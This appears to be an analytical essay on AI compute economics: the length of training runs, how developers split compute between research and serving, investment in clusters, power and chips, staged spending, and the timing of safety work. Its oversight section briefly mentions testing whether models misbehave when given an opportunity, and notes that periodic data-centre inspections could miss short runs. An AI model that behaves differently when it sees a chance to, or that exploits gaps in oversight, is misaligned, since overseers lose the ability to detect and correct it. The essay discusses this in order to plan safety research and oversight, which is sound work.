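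The rate of progress matters most when judging a longer training run. Effective compute for leading models grows about 13x a year, or 2.1x in three and a half months. A developer that doubles its run's compute by finishing three and a half months later ends up slightly behind rivals that finish at the same time. If effective compute grew only 1.9x a year, as it might after a severe slowdown, rivals would gain just 1.2x during the delay, and the longer run would increase the developer's effective compute relative to theirs by about 1.7x.

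Fast progress can also weaken the case for research, because a developer may be able to copy what others find. If efficiency improves 2.7x a year, the field halves the compute needed every 8.4 months. If copying were free and complete, a developer that halved its compute through its own research would benefit for only one or two runs before everyone had an equivalent, and renting chips would be cheaper. At 1.3x a year, the lead would last more than two and a half years, or five or six runs, and research would again be cheaper than renting chips.

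Copying still takes compute, though. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could learn from the leaders. But a lead can be short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open models four months behind the best closed ones.

### How developers divide their compute

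Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the compute used to train its released models, assuming that the company spent the money one quarter before each release.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
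| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs' higher share of MiniMax's spending might mean that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments. But Z.ai was also behind, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments usually leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

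OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's compute and experiments used 45%. Anthropic seems to have prioritized research more. According to Epoch AI, it spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses on training in 2025.

When final training runs use a small share of research compute, increasing that share takes little away from experiments. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the compute for experiments by a ninth. Doubling it again, to 40%, cuts what remains by a quarter, and a third doubling, to 80%, cuts it by two-thirds. After that, little compute is left to move to final runs, and few chips are left for finding the methods that the run after next will need.

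### When customers want the same chips

Training also competes with serving customers for compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate and compared this with the demand for tokens.

To estimate supply, it modeled every Nvidia Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It calculated how long the chips would take to do the arithmetic and to move data from memory, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests. Together, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million when each request came with 128,000 tokens of input, which can happen in long coding sessions.

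Demand was harder to estimate. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would use 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about 10x a year, as has the estimated total for all providers, while supply was growing 3.4x a year.

On those figures, there were already too few chips to serve the longest requests. For short requests, capacity was at least five times demand, but demand would catch up in about a year and a half. Supply has since grown faster than expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agents, which work through long tasks on their own, rose 4.6x in a year. At that rate, demand would take about two years to catch up.

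The growth rates are the weak part of this analysis. Token counts mix large and small models, and a small model can now do what only a large one could a year ago, so some of the growth in tokens needs much less hardware than the count implies. But the rise in rental prices in early 2026 also points to a shortage, and Anthropic reduced customers' allowances at peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) adds that part of the record capital spending goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity, which doesn't help customers who are waiting now.

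A chip shortage raises the real cost of training above the rental price. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. If half of that spending went to serving customers, as at OpenAI in 2025, each dollar of serving compute brought in about $3.40. Diverting $1.3 billion worth of chips from waiting customers to a training run would then mean losing about $4.5 billion of revenue. The higher cost wouldn't change the ranking of the three options much, because experiments need chips too, but it would favour research that depends more on people than on compute.

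### Applying the questions

The table gives answers to the first three questions for several kinds of investment. The other two answers depend on the date.

| Investment | Room left | What later runs keep | What waiting brings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters | About 20x before one run uses a tenth of all the chips sold by the end of 2026 | The chips, for perhaps five years | 1.49x more computing per dollar each year |
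| Power plants | About 40x, from 200 MW to the 8 GW projected for one run in 2030 | The plant, for decades | Little |
| Chip factories | Capacity could grow about 27% a year | More chips every year | Little |
| Text | A run about 85 times GPT-6 Astra's, at 20 tokens per parameter | All of it | Models that write better text |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Unknown | Those still hard enough to learn from | Models that write better tasks |
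| Algorithm research | Unknown | Methods that still work at larger scale | Other people's discoveries |
| Compute spent in use | No fixed limit | Nothing | Much lower prices |

#### Clusters, power plants and factories

The rise in rental prices suggests that chips are the main bottleneck in late 2026, which favours investing in clusters. But clusters also lose value faster than the other investments. If chips improve 1.49x a year, a three-year-old chip does 30% as much computing per dollar as a new one. If slower growth in AI also slowed chip improvement to 1.2x a year, the old chip would do 58% as much. A slowdown would hurt companies that had counted on selling more capacity every year, but the chips they already owned would stay useful for longer.

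Power plants are a safer purchase than chips. Chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so a gigawatt of power can support more than five times as much computing after five years. Power is also cheap compared with the chips it supplies. A gigawatt's worth of chips costs about $17 billion at 2024 prices, and would lose a third of its value, or more than $5 billion, if it sat in storage for a year waiting for electricity. A developer unsure about future growth can therefore secure land, permits and power early and decide about the chips later.

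A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one started now would open around 2031. It wouldn't relieve today's shortage, and its owner has to bet on demand well after growth may have slowed. The bet is less risky if the factory can also make chips for phones and laptops.

#### Data, tasks and algorithms

A shortage of text isn't what limits training yet, unless sparse models need far more of it than the 20-token rule implies. Collecting more would do little for the next run, though every later run could use it. Hard tasks bought today, by contrast, may be useful for only a few generations of models, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves.

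The economist Ben Golub noted in a review for Epoch AI that a software improvement helps every chip already running, while a hardware improvement helps only the chips that companies buy afterwards. Of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, about 20 million will have been sold before the year began. A method that halves the compute needed would help as much on those 20 million as on new chips.

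Research costs far more on large models than on small ones. METR estimates that each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes $2,500 of labour. At that rate, halving the training time takes 69 improvements and costs about $170,000, compared with the $3 billion to $6 billion estimated from OpenAI's spending. The two figures measure different things, but most of the gap probably comes from testing ideas on large models. Research on small models that carries over to large ones is therefore very good value, if a developer can tell in advance which ideas will carry over.

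#### Compute spent in use

A developer can also improve answers by letting the model reason for longer. This requires no construction and the developer can stop at any time, but the cost recurs with every answer. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level, so a customer whose task isn't urgent may do best to wait.

Training a heavily used model more can reduce the total compute it needs. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that 10 to 100 times the training compute saves about nine-tenths of the compute needed to run the model. The extra training is worthwhile if serving customers with the original model would take more than 10 times its training compute under the more favourable estimate, or 110 times under the less favourable one. OpenAI's division of compute implies an average ratio of about ten, so extra training would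 begin to be worthwhile only under the more favourable estimate. A widely used model could easily have a higher ratio.

### Spending at once or in stages

These comparisons cover a few billion dollars at a time. How much the world should invest altogether is much more disputed. One extreme estimate comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best investment for 2025 in the model was $25 trillion, or about a quarter of world output. Actual spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

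GATE gets there in four steps:

1. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute.
2. More effective compute automates a larger share of the tasks that people do.
3. AI workers doing those tasks raise output, and the economy reinvests part of it.
4. An imaginary planner, acting for everyone, chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all their work, reaching that point even one year sooner would be worth trillions of dollars.

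In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation needs. It can also build as fast as it likes, at a price. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives this cost for adding an amount I to a stock of ordinary capital K, and treats compute in a similar way:

cost = I + a × I² ÷ (2K)

The stock can always grow faster, but faster growth is expensive. The constant a is measured in years. If it is one year, doubling the stock within a year costs about 1.5 times the normal price, and a tenfold increase costs 5.5 times.

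Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, disagree on both points. They call GATE's result dubious, although Ho also co-wrote the article that defends it. Nobody knows what AI will earn, and spending more can't eliminate some delays. They expect investors to expand capacity about tenfold at a time, see what it earns, and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

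GATE can model uncertainty, but not the kind that investors face. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could reach 100%. Together with lower returns to research, this cut the best investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 15 times the actual level. In this setting, the two possibilities look identical until AI has automated 30% of tasks, so a small first stage would teach the planner nothing. The case for investing in stages assumes that each tenfold expansion reveals a good deal about the next.

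#### What waiting for results is worth

A rough calculation shows when stages are better. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold expansion might cost $10 trillion. Investors could spend that at once or go through stages of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Suppose each of the first two stages has a 50% chance of justifying the next, and the last one works if both did. Expected spending by stages is then

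$0.1 trillion + 0.5 × $1 trillion + 0.25 × $10 trillion = $3.1 trillion

which saves $6.9 trillion. The price is time. If lead times grow by a year for each tenfold increase, the stages might take 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 years, or 13.5 years in all, compared with 5.5 for building everything at once.

If success means full automation, worth $50 trillion a year, a 25% chance of losing eight years of it is an expected loss of $100 trillion. For the world as a whole, spending all the money at once would be far better than spending it in stages. But investors would keep only part of that value, and if they expected to keep less than about 7%, they would do better with stages. Discounting future income and counting earnings from the early stages would raise that threshold.

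The disagreement is therefore partly about whose money is at stake. It is also about whether $10 trillion of orders could produce data centres in five and a half years, which modelling cannot settle. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho consider its forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still think it is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm AI might do.

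#### A company that tried to stay cautious

In early 2026, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company didn't buy more compute if very powerful AI was close. Amodei answered that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). He said that being wrong about the rate of growth by a single year would be enough to bankrupt the company. He preferred to risk having too little compute to serve every customer.

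That caution made compute more expensive for Anthropic. According to Sacra, its ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of costlier short-term compute, about half of its compute spending that quarter.

By October, Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. That sum would cover 14 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and its cash at $131 billion. Anthropic did wait for revenue before committing, as the case for investing in stages would lead us to expect. But the next stage was more than ten times the size of the last, and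 it began in a quarter when, by Mowshowitz's account, growth had slowed.

### Safety research and oversight

Governments and safety researchers also make plans that depend on how training will grow, including some that depend on how long a training run lasts. A longer run gives researchers more time to examine a model's internals while it trains, or to test whether it misbehaves when it appears to have an opportunity. It also gives inspectors who visit data centres more chances to notice the run.

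Such plans should allow for months at most, and possibly much less, because the length of training runs is limited. Colossus 2 could do all of GPT-6 Astra's training in about 18 days at 40% utilisation, so an inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run. Some rounds of reinforcement learning take less than two days. Continuous records of activity on large clusters would be more reliable than visits, and would also cover a model that its developer never stops updating.

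Other plans depend on model size. A researcher may want to know whether a safety method still works on a model trained with 100 times as much compute. That model would arrive in about three years if training compute grew 5x a year, but would take more than 11 years at 1.5x. If growth is slow, studying existing models makes more sense, including how new training methods affect them. Slow growth would also leave more time for work that has to be finished before much larger models arrive.

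Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any given threshold of training compute will grow faster and faster, so regulators enforcing a rule with a fixed threshold would have more and more models to examine. Slower compute growth would ease that, but better algorithms would still make the threshold less meaningful. If algorithms become 2.7x more efficient each year, a model that needs 1e27 FLOP to train today would need only 1e26 in a little over two years. A rule meant to catch dangerous abilities therefore needs tests of what models can do, however fast compute grows.

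The riskiest plan is one that relies on a slowdown to finish in time. Whitfill and colleagues expect AI that can do month-long tasks in 2033 if there is a slowdown, but it would arrive in 2027 if time horizons kept doubling every four months. A safety programme that finishes in 2032 would be a year early under the first forecast and five years late under the second. If researchers prepare for fast progress and a slowdown comes, they will have finished early, which is a much smaller loss.

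### Deciding when the date is uncertain

The same uncertainty is a good reason not to base any large decision on a ceiling. If training runs keep growing 5x a year, a single run will reach the limit on available chips between early 2029 and mid-2035, depending on how fast the world's stock of chips grows and how much of it one run can use. That range is longer than the useful life of a chip. Earlier forecasts were no more reliable. A developer that followed advice from 2022 to favour researchers over computing power would have missed most of a 3,000-fold increase in training compute.

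Waiting until the date is clear isn't safe either, because a developer that guesses too low loses customers. The chance of demand that justifies buying more capacity can be surprisingly modest. If a dollar of compute brings in R dollars of revenue when customers need it and nothing when they don't, buying it is worthwhile when

chance that customers need it > 1 ÷ R

The chance that growth continues has to be above 58% with Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of 1.72, and above 48% with its second-quarter ratio of 2.08. If the developer could rent out unwanted chips for half their cost, the 58% would fall to 41%. Other costs, such as staff, would raise all three percentages. A developer that thinks growth has a 50% chance of continuing would buy in two of the three cases, so an even chance of reaching a ceiling isn't enough reason to stop building.

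However, resale protects a company only from its own bad luck. If growth slowed across the industry, many developers would try to rent out chips at the same time and rental prices would collapse. A company that borrows to build should therefore work out whether it could survive several years in which its chips earn almost nothing, even if it thinks this is unlikely.
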